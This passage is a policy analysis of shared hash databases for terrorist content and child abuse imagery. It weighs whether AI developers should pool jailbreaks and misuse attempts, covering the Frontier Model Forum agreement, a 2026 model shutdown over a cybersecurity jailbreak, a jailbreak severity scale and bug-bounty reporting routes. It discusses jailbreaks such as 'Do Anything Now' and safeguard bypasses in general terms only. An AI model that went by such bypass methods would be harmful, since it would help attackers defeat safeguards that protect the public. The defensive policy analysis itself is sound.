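Members' feedback doesn't establish that almost all the entries are correct, because members decide for themselves which hashes to comment on. They are most likely to comment when a moderator is already looking at a match, so a hash will probably have no feedback if it has never matched anything or if a company's software deletes its matches before anyone looks. In a database of 2.3 million hashes, 2% is about 46,000. If GIFCT had chosen that many hashes at random and had members check them, it could have measured a low error rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

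The annual figure can also omit mistakes that members have found. Suppose members dispute 1,000 hashes over a year, and the companies that added those hashes agree and delete 900. At the end of the year, the database contains only 100 disputed hashes. GIFCT lists feedback from other members as one reason companies delete hashes, but doesn't say how many they delete for that reason.

Even complete feedback would miss some errors. Members give feedback on the entry, so a company could agree that a video meets the rule and then wrongly remove a news report containing it. The news organisation cannot take part in the feedback system.

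A proper check of the database would be harder for GIFCT than it was for NCMEC, because only the member companies hold the original images and videos, and each deletes its copies after a set period to comply with privacy law. GIFCT lets the companies decide whether to withdraw the hash as well, and some do. If a hash stays in the database after the original is deleted, an auditor can't verify that it belongs there.

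GIFCT has been trying to get more feedback for years. In March 2023, it held a hackathon with Meta, partly to help members label hashes and comment on them (GIFCT, 2023). The following year, it asked researchers from START, an American consortium that studies terrorism, to lead a review of the database. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes plans for about five meetings between April and October 2024. The researchers consulted member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations about how members used the database, how effective it was and what it should include.

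According to GIFCT, the review found that members face barriers to giving feedback and to using some of the database's other functions. It also produced recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out during 2025. At the end of that year, the share of hashes with feedback was still about 2%. Consultation can explain why companies neglect a feature, but finding out how many entries are wrong requires examining them, as Concentrix did.

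### Does anyone look before removing?

GIFCT responds to worries about over-removal by saying that adding a hash does not trigger automatic action on another member's service, because each company applies its own rules. In the example in its 2025 report, a second company sends the matching post to a human reviewer, who confirms the match before the company acts.

This is an accurate description of the database, which can't delete anything. It is less reassuring about the members, because a company can set its own software to remove every match, applying its rules without anyone reading the post. GIFCT's annual report doesn't give the number of members that review matches before removing posts.

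Small companies have the strongest reason not to review each match. GIFCT's members include both Meta and JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site founded by a single Polish developer. Suppose a site of that size gets 500 matches a day and a moderator needs one minute for each. Reviewing them would take more than eight hours a day, before the moderator handled any user complaints. The owner could hire someone, ignore most of the matches, or let the software delete them, and automatic deletion is the cheapest way to avoid hosting terrorist propaganda.

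GIFCT requires members to be able to review users' reports and appeals, and its staff help applicants meet that standard. An appeal can restore a wrongly removed post, but only if the user notices the removal and complains. Many won't, particularly if they uploaded the material years ago, and some, including people who filmed the war in Syria, have since died.

Regulation may soon extend hash matching to companies with even fewer staff. Baker (2026), a campaigner at Open Rights Group, expects Ofcom's rule on matching terrorist content to reach many small file-sharing services that people in Britain can use. He predicts they will have to comply, block British visitors or ignore the fines. Those that comply will need a list of hashes, and a service run by volunteers is unlikely to have anyone qualified to judge whether a clip is propaganda or journalism.

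Little is known about how small members behave. The documented failures come from two of the world's largest companies. Meta removed the Colombian cartoon automatically, and Amazon reported more than a million matches before people had checked them. Both could afford reviewers, so GIFCT cannot assume that a company that can afford to check matches will do so.

### Which kind of material do AI prompts resemble?

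NCMEC's error rate is low partly because of its subject. Child abuse imagery is illegal almost everywhere, and possessing it is generally a crime whatever the owner's reason, so a reviewer can usually decide by looking at the picture. Laws differ on some borderline images. For example, Concentrix found five cartoons that fell outside the definition in US federal law but could be illegal in Britain.

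Terrorist content has no such settled boundary. Tech Against Terrorism, which runs its own collection of hashes, argues that work on other online harms has had decades of established law and investment behind it, while terrorist material needs more nuanced checking. To reduce the difficulty, GIFCT limits its database to severe material on which its members broadly agree. This makes wrong entries less likely, but it doesn't help a moderator tell whether the person posting the material is a recruiter or a reporter.

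Most AI misuse attempts are closer to terrorist content. A question about how a particular kind of ransomware encrypts files is legal to ask in most places, and it could come from a criminal or from a hospital technician trying to recover patients' records. GIFCT can at least start from who made a video, and a clip from an ISIS media office is propaganda wherever it turns up. A prompt has no comparable origin, because two people with opposite purposes can type the same words. The best evidence of their purpose may be the rest of the conversation or the account's history, which a repository would probably leave out to protect users' privacy.

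Some requests are much more like abuse imagery. If a user uploads a photograph of a child and asks a model to make it sexual, a reviewer can tell that the request is harmful without further context.

Jailbreaks are easier to check than most misuse attempts because a reviewer can run one on a model and see whether it gets past the safeguards. But the reviewer can't tell much about a person from the jailbreak they used, even if it works. The "Do Anything Now" jailbreak circulated widely among ChatGPT's users, and a match on its text would have flagged safety researchers and bored teenagers as well as people planning harm.

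## Secrecy and the widening of scope

A database's operator can change the inclusion rule to cover material that the founders never planned to block. GIFCT has widened its rule twice, in 2019 and after a review in 2021, while keeping the entries closed to outsiders. Critics see a censorship tool expanding where the public can't see it. GIFCT says it was partly correcting a disproportionate focus on Islamist groups, which some of the same critics had complained about.

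### From a list of groups to a test of behaviour

Technology companies announced the database in December 2016. According to GIFCT (2021), a member could at first add an image or video only if it had removed the item from its own service as terrorist content and the producer was on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. Governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, but companies with different policies could all accept the UN list. Because of this rule, nearly every entry came from al-Qaeda, the Taliban, ISIS or another UN-listed group.

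The Christchurch gunman did not belong to a listed group, so the rule did not cover his video. GIFCT made an exception for it and in April 2019 turned the exception into a general procedure that let members add other attackers' footage. By July 2021, GIFCT had used the procedure twice, after attacks on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and an entertainment district in Glendale, Arizona.

The new procedure did not cover most manifestos. Anders Breivik, for example, published a manifesto before killing 77 people in Norway in 2011, but he had no connection to a listed group. The database also accepted only images and videos, while manifestos usually circulate as PDFs. Members could therefore share hashes of the Christchurch gunman's video but not of his manifesto. A few months later, a man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, cited that manifesto as an inspiration.

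After commissioning proposals from outside researchers, GIFCT added manifestos, publications carrying a violent group's branding, and web addresses that Tech Against Terrorism had reported to companies. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that GIFCT would use lists from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The additions would include material from neo-Nazis and two American far-right groups, the Proud Boys and the Three Percenters.

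GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out the resulting rule, under which an item can qualify in any of three ways.

| Route | Who made the item | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UN list | A terrorist group on the UN list | None |
| Attack | An attacker or accomplice, after GIFCT has opened hash sharing for that attack | None |
| Behaviour | Anyone except an official government body | It has a logo, slogan or similar mark of a violent movement, the movement's core beliefs include hatred of a protected group, and the item itself calls for violence. It must also be a manifesto, a branded publication or a reported web address |

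The rule is still stricter towards some producers than others. An ISIS leaflet about vaccination could enter the database because ISIS made it, whereas a neo-Nazi leaflet would have to call for violence. A film in which a national army urged civilians to massacre a minority would fail the behaviour test because the army is a government body. A pamphlet from a movement that wanted to kill tax inspectors would probably fail it too, since the list of protected characteristics doesn't include occupation or political opinion.

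GIFCT describes this history as a move from lists to behaviour. Members were already labelling videos by behaviour in 2019, for example as recruitment or glorification, but those videos had qualified because of who made them. Since the 2021 review, behaviour has also been a reason to add an item.

### What the published figures reveal

GIFCT publishes the share of hashes with each behaviour label. The 2019 figures below come from Just Security's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism’s ‘Transparency Report’ Raises More Questions*, a critique of GIFCT's first transparency report. The later figures come from the 2021 review, GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024), and the following year's report. All are shares of the whole database.

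| Label | 2019 | July 2021 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 85.5% | 77.2% | 62% | 69% |
| Graphic violence | 4.8% | 14.3% | 16% | 15% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 9.1% | 1.7% | 6% | 5% |
| Imminent, credible threat | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |

GIFCT's published figure for glorification at the end of 2024 was 75.94%, 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier. About half of that increase comes from a change of denominator, because the 2023 figure was a share of all hashes and the 2024 figure was a share of the 91% that had a behaviour label.

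These labels don't show whether too much of the database was Islamist material, which was the question behind the 2021 review. GIFCT would have to publish a breakdown by group or ideology to answer it. Members can attach ideology labels, such as "far-right" or "Islamist extremism", but only 7% of hashes had one at the end of 2023, and GIFCT's account of its labels for 2024 leaves them out.

At a rough minimum, far-right material made up about 7% of the database at the end of 2024. About 13% of hashes had a label for a particular attack, and 57% of those came from the attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, New York, all by far-right gunmen. Footage from Christchurch and Halle already made up 6.6% of the database in July 2021, before the second widening.

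Any far-right propaganda that members added under the behaviour test would be additional to this, but it can't be counted from GIFCT's figures. The database contained only about 200 distinct texts among its 408,000 items at the end of 2024, so manifestos have added very little. Branded images and videos may have added much more.

### Who can look inside, and who decides

The inclusion rule, the percentages for each label and the names of the companies connected to the database are public, but only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can see the entries. An auditor could do little with a leaked copy without the originals, which only the members hold.

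Some secrecy is necessary, because if anyone could check a file against the database, a propagandist could keep editing a video until it no longer matched. That is a good reason to hide the hashes from uploaders, but a weak reason to refuse an auditor who has promised confidentiality.

Members' own reports do little to fill the gap. According to *Pathways to Meaningful Transparency*, written by Beall, Cocker and colleagues (2023) for a GIFCT working group, 15 of the 50 leading content-sharing services published reports on terrorist material in 2022, up from five in 2020. But the companies used such different definitions and formats that readers could not easily compare the results.

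GIFCT's *Governance* page lists five companies on the Operating Board for 2026. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube sit on it as founders, while Discord and Twitch hold the two seats that members fill by annual election. In 2021 BSR, a non-profit that works with companies on human rights, recommended expanding the board beyond the founders, and GIFCT (2025) linked the election of Discord and Twitch to that advice. The founders still have a majority, and technology companies hold every seat.

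An Independent Advisory Committee advises GIFCT's board. Most of its members come from civil society, broadly defined, and the rest represent six governments, the European Union and a UN counterterrorism body. The committee publishes an annual report, and its chair attends board meetings. But the board reviews and changes the committee's membership, and GIFCT's description of the committee's role does not include a right to inspect entries or overrule a decision.

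In practice, the committee writes reports and memos. GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee (2024) lists subjects such as working groups, fundraising and expansion to new platforms, along with two requests to the board, about members' compliance and hiring an executive director. The committee also made 31 recommendations for 2024. One aim was more transparency between GIFCT, the board and the committee, according to the committee's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024* (2025). This suggests that even the official advisers felt poorly informed. In GIFCT's *Response to IAC Annual Report*, the board defended the existing structure as keeping the organisation focused on its core mission.

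In *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021), GIFCT's executive director stated that governments may not add hashes directly. For 2023, GIFCT reported no formal government requests for data or for access to hashed content. Its report for 2024 has no section on the subject, so readers can't tell whether there were no requests or GIFCT stopped reporting them.

Even a figure of zero would cover only formal requests to GIFCT itself, which tells governments to contact member companies about specific content. If a government persuaded one member to remove a video, and that member added the video's hash to the database, the government would have influenced every other member's service without making a request that GIFCT had to count.

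### The critics' case

Just Security objected to the share of hashes labelled as glorification in 2019, because it was the vaguest category. GIFCT defined it as content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact", which could cover an expression of sympathy or a news report. Threats of imminent violence, which almost everyone would agree to remove, made up less than half a percent of the hashes. To show how such vague terms can be misapplied, the critique cites a 2016 case in which Facebook deleted posts by journalists and academics about the death of a Kashmiri separatist, claiming that the posts praised or supported terrorism.

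The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2019, an item's producer still had to be a UN-listed group or an attacker, which should have excluded most ordinary users' opinions. A film celebrating a beheading would also have had the same label as a mild eulogy, but nobody outside the member companies could find out which kind was more common.

In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Douek (2020) describes how cooperation between platforms spreads from one subject to the next. She uses "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove content or people "without adequate oversight". Companies first shared hashes of child abuse images. In 2016 they hesitated to do the same for terrorist content, because terrorism was much less clearly defined, but they agreed by the end of the year under the threat of European legislation. By 2020, politicians and researchers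 were citing one or both schemes as models for tackling foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and other harms.

StopNCII, launched the following year, took hash sharing into another subject. A shared database of AI misuse attempts would take it further still.

Douek also argues that joint action makes companies' decisions look more authoritative than they are. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's members announced they had added more than 800 hashes to the database. Outsiders couldn't tell what share of the circulating versions these covered, or whether some came from legitimate news reports.

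Douek doesn't want companies to stop cooperating. JustPaste.it's sole operator struggled to moderate Arabic posts when ISIS supporters began using his site, and one option was to remove Arabic altogether. Joining GIFCT gave him a more precise way to find the propaganda. She criticizes companies for building these systems in response to crises and postponing the independent oversight that the systems needed from the start.

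Many human rights groups refused to take part on those terms. Human Rights Watch (2020) published a letter that 18 organisations had sent to the founding companies that February, explaining why they would not apply to join the advisory committee. They feared that their presence would be "window-dressing" and that sitting beside governments would compromise their independence. They asked for an outside audit, and for GIFCT or its members to keep the material behind the hashes so that an auditor could examine it. Their absence left the committee almost entirely to government officials and academics, a drawback that several of them acknowledged in July.

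The letter's complaints about scope are in tension. Its signatories objected to the database's growth, but also to the lack of any sign that GIFCT was looking beyond Islamist material. GIFCT could have reduced that imbalance by deleting some of the existing material, but it chose to add other groups' material instead.

### The rights argument for widening

Between December 2020 and May 2021, BSR assessed GIFCT's effects on human rights. GIFCT commissioned and paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR consulted more than 40 people and organisations and made 47 recommendations. Its *Human Rights Assessment* (2021) traces the bias to counterterrorism as a whole, which has focused disproportionately on groups that distort Islam. GIFCT cited BSR's finding that many of those consulted saw the same bias in the database's narrow scope.

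GIFCT's own figures lend support to this widespread view. In July 2021, about 93% of the database had labels for material from UN-listed groups, and the other 7% came from three attacks. Listed groups may well have produced most of the terrorist propaganda online at the time, but the rule would still have excluded a neo-Nazi recruitment video no matter how many people had shared it.

This imbalance exposed Muslims to more wrongful removals. It also gave them less protection against propaganda from white supremacists, whose targets include Muslims, as the Christchurch attack had shown.

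GIFCT's record is worse on the oversight that BSR wanted to accompany the wider scope. Rasmussen promised to expand transparency and oversight within six to twelve months, but he listed outside review of entries, researcher access and compulsory human review before hashing as longer-term commitments and considerations. GIFCT published the wider rule in 2022 and still has no independent audit of the entries.

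### Telling drift from correction

Expanding the database's scope corrects an earlier omission if the original purpose, applied evenly, would have covered the new material from the start. If the case for expanding it depends on a new purpose, or on the convenience of already having a database, the scope is drifting.

Suppose AI developers start a repository of requests for help writing ransomware, and later notice that it contains only requests in English. Adding the same requests in Russian would correct an omission, but it would be drift to add requests for help pirating films just because the members' software is already connected. The film studios might have a good argument for blocking those requests, but they would have to make it without relying on the existence of the ransomware repository.

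Anyone proposing to widen the database's scope should be able to name an item that the current rule excludes and explain why it does the same harm as items already included. They should also name a similar item that would still be excluded. An outsider should be able to check a sample of the new entries, because members can apply a fair rule unevenly.

By this test, adding attackers' footage was a correction. The Christchurch video served the same purpose as an ISIS execution video, and the old rule excluded it only because the gunman did not belong to a listed group. Manifestos also pass, since GIFCT could name the documents and point to killers who had cited earlier ones. Branded publications pass in principle, because the behaviour test excludes much material, but outsiders cannot judge whether members apply that test properly.

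Web addresses are more doubtful than hashes because a page can change after someone lists its address, whereas a video's hash always refers to the same video. Douek recounts how a French government unit sent the Internet Archive more than 500 addresses of supposed terrorist propaganda in April 2019, including Project Gutenberg's page of out-of-copyright texts and a huge collection of Grateful Dead recordings. GIFCT also requires listed addresses to meet its other conditions, but an auditor could check this only with a copy of the page as the reviewer saw it.

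Some of the pressure to widen the scope has come from the committee that might have resisted it. In GIFCT's report for 2023, the committee's chair, Ghayda Hassan, urged the organisation to look beyond official terrorist designations and find solutions for "borderline content", including dehumanisation and misinformation. She didn't specifically propose adding these to the hash database. Adding misinformation would be drift, because a false claim about a vaccine does a different kind of harm from a film of a murder.

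The rule is likely to change again. In its strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, GIFCT promised to re-examine it and expressed interest in sharing signals other than hashes. The rule already covers synthetic material from terrorist producers. That is an easy case, because a recruitment video can recruit people whether or not it was filmed. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among that year's seven new members, so an AI developer now has a direct interest in what the next version covers.

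The same test can justify narrowing a database. If a neo-Nazi leaflet must call for violence to be included, an even-handed rule would require the same of an ISIS leaflet, and members would delete the entries that didn't meet that requirement.

### Whether the law kept child-safety lists in bounds

The child-protection hash lists have grown enormously, but the criteria for inclusion have not changed comparably. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* still describes the organisation's work as dealing with images and videos of child sexual abuse. The criteria have probably stayed stable largely because they rest on a legal definition. When Concentrix audited NCMEC's list, its moderators could compare every entry with a definition in federal law that NCMEC had not written and could not widen.

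Some cases remain unclear under the law. Douek recalls that in 2008 the IWF mistakenly listed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in Britain temporarily couldn't edit any page on the site.

Companies have widened the kinds of data they share about child abuse. The Tech Coalition's annual report for 2025 covers exchanges of keywords as well as hashes, and Lantern carries usernames, web addresses and prompts for generative AI. The data still concerns child sexual exploitation, so the change is mostly in its form. But a reviewer can't rely much on a legal definition of an abuse image to judge a keyword, since an offender's code word may be an ordinary word to everyone else.

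Most entries in an AI misuse repository would have the same problem. Few prompts are illegal in themselves, so the operator could not rely on a statute to define the repository's limits. It would have to set them itself, and its members could vote to change them.

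## What AI developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement lets the leading AI developers exchange jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum. The agreement began with a narrow scope, as did GIFCT's database, which Microsoft and Google (through YouTube) had already seen expand beyond its original rule.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum mostly passed on lessons from work its members had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking techniques, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. This didn't cover findings that a company wanted to keep confidential. The Forum spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what they could exchange privately, and all the member firms signed the resulting agreement. The Forum's *FMF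 Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safeguards or security | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical clues |
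| Capabilities of concern | Things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, acting without human control |

Participation is voluntary and open only to member firms. The agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so a request for help blackmailing a former partner would probably fall outside it. But if the user made the request with a jailbreak that also worked on questions about nerve agents, the jailbreak could qualify.

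Only part of what AI developers already share resembles a database of misuse attempts. If a developer finds that its new model can plan a cyberattack unaided and tells its competitors, it is sharing a fact about its own product, and users may not have done anything wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including "jailbreak repositories", so at least some of them have evidently shared whole collections as well as single findings. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could help a defender or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier AI developers.

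The update contains no figures. Outsiders don't know how many jailbreaks the members have exchanged, which companies supplied them, or whether anyone trained a classifier on them. The Forum says the information "has supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer, which could be true even if firms made little use of it. By contrast, GIFCT counts its entries, and Lantern counts the accounts its members acted against.

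Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public information on how much members use the Forum's channel. There are good reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but it's hard to see how an attacker could exploit a yearly total.

### Sharing evidence of model copying

The best-documented case of rivals pooling information through the Forum concerns adversarial distillation, which threatens their business as well as public safety. In distillation, a developer prompts one AI model for large numbers of answers and uses them to train another. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when a developer uses someone else's model without permission.

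Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but all three companies had recently released information about distillation attacks on their services, as Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that month.

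Developers have a strong financial motive to stop unauthorized copying of their models. American authorities estimate that it costs the country's AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The Frontier Model Forum argues in *Adversarial Distillation* that copying is also a safety risk, because a copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. For example, if a developer has taught its model to refuse questions about pathogens, a copycat can train on the model's answers about biology and leave out the refusals.

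This sort of exchange needs different data from a jailbreak repository. Suppose a company wants to copy a model's skill at mathematics and sends it 200,000 algebra problems through 400 accounts. A schoolchild might send any one of these prompts, so a list of forbidden prompts wouldn't help. The evidence is in patterns across accounts, such as accounts that pay with related cards and work through the same textbook in order. If the company splits the prompts evenly among three developers' models, each developer sees only a third of them. The developers would therefore have to share "signals" about accounts, to use Lantern's term.

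The episode shows that fierce competitors can cooperate when each of them is losing money. It's weaker evidence that they would work as hard on a threat that doesn't directly cost them money, since a developer that helps a rival block a would-be poisoner recovers no revenue.

### AI developers in the older consortia

AI developers have also begun to join the organizations that social media companies built. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, the year GIFCT ran a working group on the threats and opportunities of AI. OpenAI sits on the board of the Tech Coalition, which runs Lantern.

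Hash lists are useful to chatbot companies for the same reason they are useful to photo-sharing sites, which is that users upload images to both. They help much less with misuse specific to AI, because a newly generated image is not in any database and prompts are easy to reword. Lantern is the more relevant precedent, since its members already exchange some prompts.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, a single jailbreak led the US government to force one of the most capable AI models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos 5.

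Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a series of prompts that got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials two days after the release, according to press reports collected in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. The officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

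On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

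The two sides disagree about what happened in those calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard earlier about a threat to national security.

They also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described a technique for finding a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

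Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Three less capable ones, including a competitor's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and all eight it tried could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from this technique, since an attacker could have used a weaker model without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also called the work "routine" and defensive, although the list of risky uses it published soon afterwards includes writing exploits among activities with a high potential for harm.

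Anthropic then trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models four days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

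The episode showed a limit of voluntary sharing. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and its agreement covers vulnerabilities such as a way past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Yet the warning that mattered went from Amazon's chief executive to the White House. The agreement lets members tell one another about flaws, but because it is voluntary, it can't make a company tell the affected developer first or give that developer time to respond.

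The order may also have made developers warier. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. The same worry applies to a shared repository. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak in its own model and adds it to a pool that five competitors can read. Any of them could pass it to an official, and the developer could lose its main product for 18 days, so it would be safer to fix the flaw without sharing it.

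Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, let officials test the safeguards it builds in response, and take part in the government's planned clearinghouse for software flaws. These promises cover Anthropic's dealings with the government, so other developers still depend on the Forum and on Anthropic's goodwill for such information.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

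Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about whether the jailbreak was serious, and the two sides had no agreed standard for judging that. CNAS recommended on 26 June that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity. A few days later, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

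An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up an expert |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets does it work on? | A single software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
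| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | It works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informative only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1. Readers would therefore learn very little about the danger posed by a repository's entries if it published only how many it had.

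A prompt can score high on one axis and low on another. One that anyone can copy from a forum gets full marks for discoverability and probably for ease. But if it only gets the model to explain something that free software already does, its capability gain is zero, which ends the assessment at CJS-0 regardless of the other axes.

The calculated level is a floor, so an assessor can raise the final level but can't lower it. Anthropic says an assessor might raise it if, for example, a narrow technique happens to reveal a critical flaw in software that millions of people use, or if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon. The floor makes it harder for a company to lower an embarrassing result at the last minute. It protects less against a company that scores the axes too leniently, particularly capability gain.

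Anthropic illustrates that axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the result is CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing, because every security scanner already looks for it.

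A severity label in a shared database would need a date, and somebody would have to reassess it, because the factors behind it change. Capability gain tends to fall as other tools improve, while discoverability can rise suddenly. A secret jailbreak that scores zero for discoverability would score the maximum if a participating developer leaked it, so pooling jailbreaks could make some of them more severe.

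On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would probably have scored CJS-0, because other models could do everything it unlocked. Anthropic wrote the scale, which gives this jailbreak a very low score, just after its model was banned over it. Comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can already do is still sensible, since a government gains little by shutting down a model over something any competitor's model will do. But the comparison depends on which other tools count as available, and the developer under suspicion should not decide that.

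In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026) compares it with CVSS, the security industry's scoring system for ordinary software flaws. The Forum's system grades a jailbreak's capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, so the most important change may be who is proposing the standard. Competitors can more easily adopt a rating from an industry body than one from a single company with a recent grievance, though developers would still be setting the terms on which others judge their products.

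### What outsiders can report

Developers can pool only the jailbreaks they know about, and many of the people who find jailbreaks don't work for a developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how hard it is for these outsiders to report what they find. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, and most of those routes came with heavy restrictions.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main drawback |
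|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bug bounty | The same |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5 | Unpaid, and limited to one model and one subject |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | No assurance of a reply |
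| Meta | None, as its programme for security flaws excludes jailbreaks | |

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The non-disclosure agreements for Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties guard against a researcher posting a working CBRN jailbreak online, which could help someone build a weapon before the developer fixed the flaw. But the agreements still apply well after the fix. Anthropic's covers jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" unless the company consents, and OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

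The worst consequence for a shared repository is that a researcher may not be free to warn a second developer. Suppose a biologist joins one company's bounty programme, finds a jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and suspects it would work on three competitors' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it's unclear whether the agreement would let her tell those competitors. The company that paid her could pass the jailbreak on through the Forum, but it doesn't have to, and she may never find out whether it did. If she hadn't joined the programme, she would have been free to warn everyone but might have had no safe way to reach them.

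Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 shows that a developer can manage without such terms. Anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They may also report it to any other developer it affects, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set this up after the shutdown, when it badly needed to show that it took such reports seriously. Its rules for CBRN jailbreaks, which could be far more deadly, remained much stricter. That danger is a reason to restrict publication, but it hardly justifies stopping a researcher from telling another developer's safety team.

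Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because, it argues, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers to take reports of them through its products. The argument has some merit, because a programmer can often fix a software flaw for good by correcting it in one place, whereas retraining a model to resist one trick may leave a slightly different trick working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report supports them, since it had a new classifier within weeks, though the classifier blocked harmless requests more often.

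Even if Google is right about how long a proper fix takes, it still needs to know what to fix. Users can give a dangerous answer a thumbs-down and tick a box marked "Offensive/Unsafe", but this records only that one answer. A researcher with a universal jailbreak needs to explain a method that could produce thousands of dangerous answers.

Emailed reports can also get no substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's dedicated address for safety reports. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

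The company may have had too few people reading the inbox. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest instead that a developer might prefer to have no record of a warning. If somebody later used the jailbreak to hurt people, the victims' lawyers could use an acknowledged report as evidence of negligence. They don't show that this has affected how any company handled a particular report. But the same incentive would apply to a shared repository, because every entry a member downloads would be a dated record that the member knew about the flaw.

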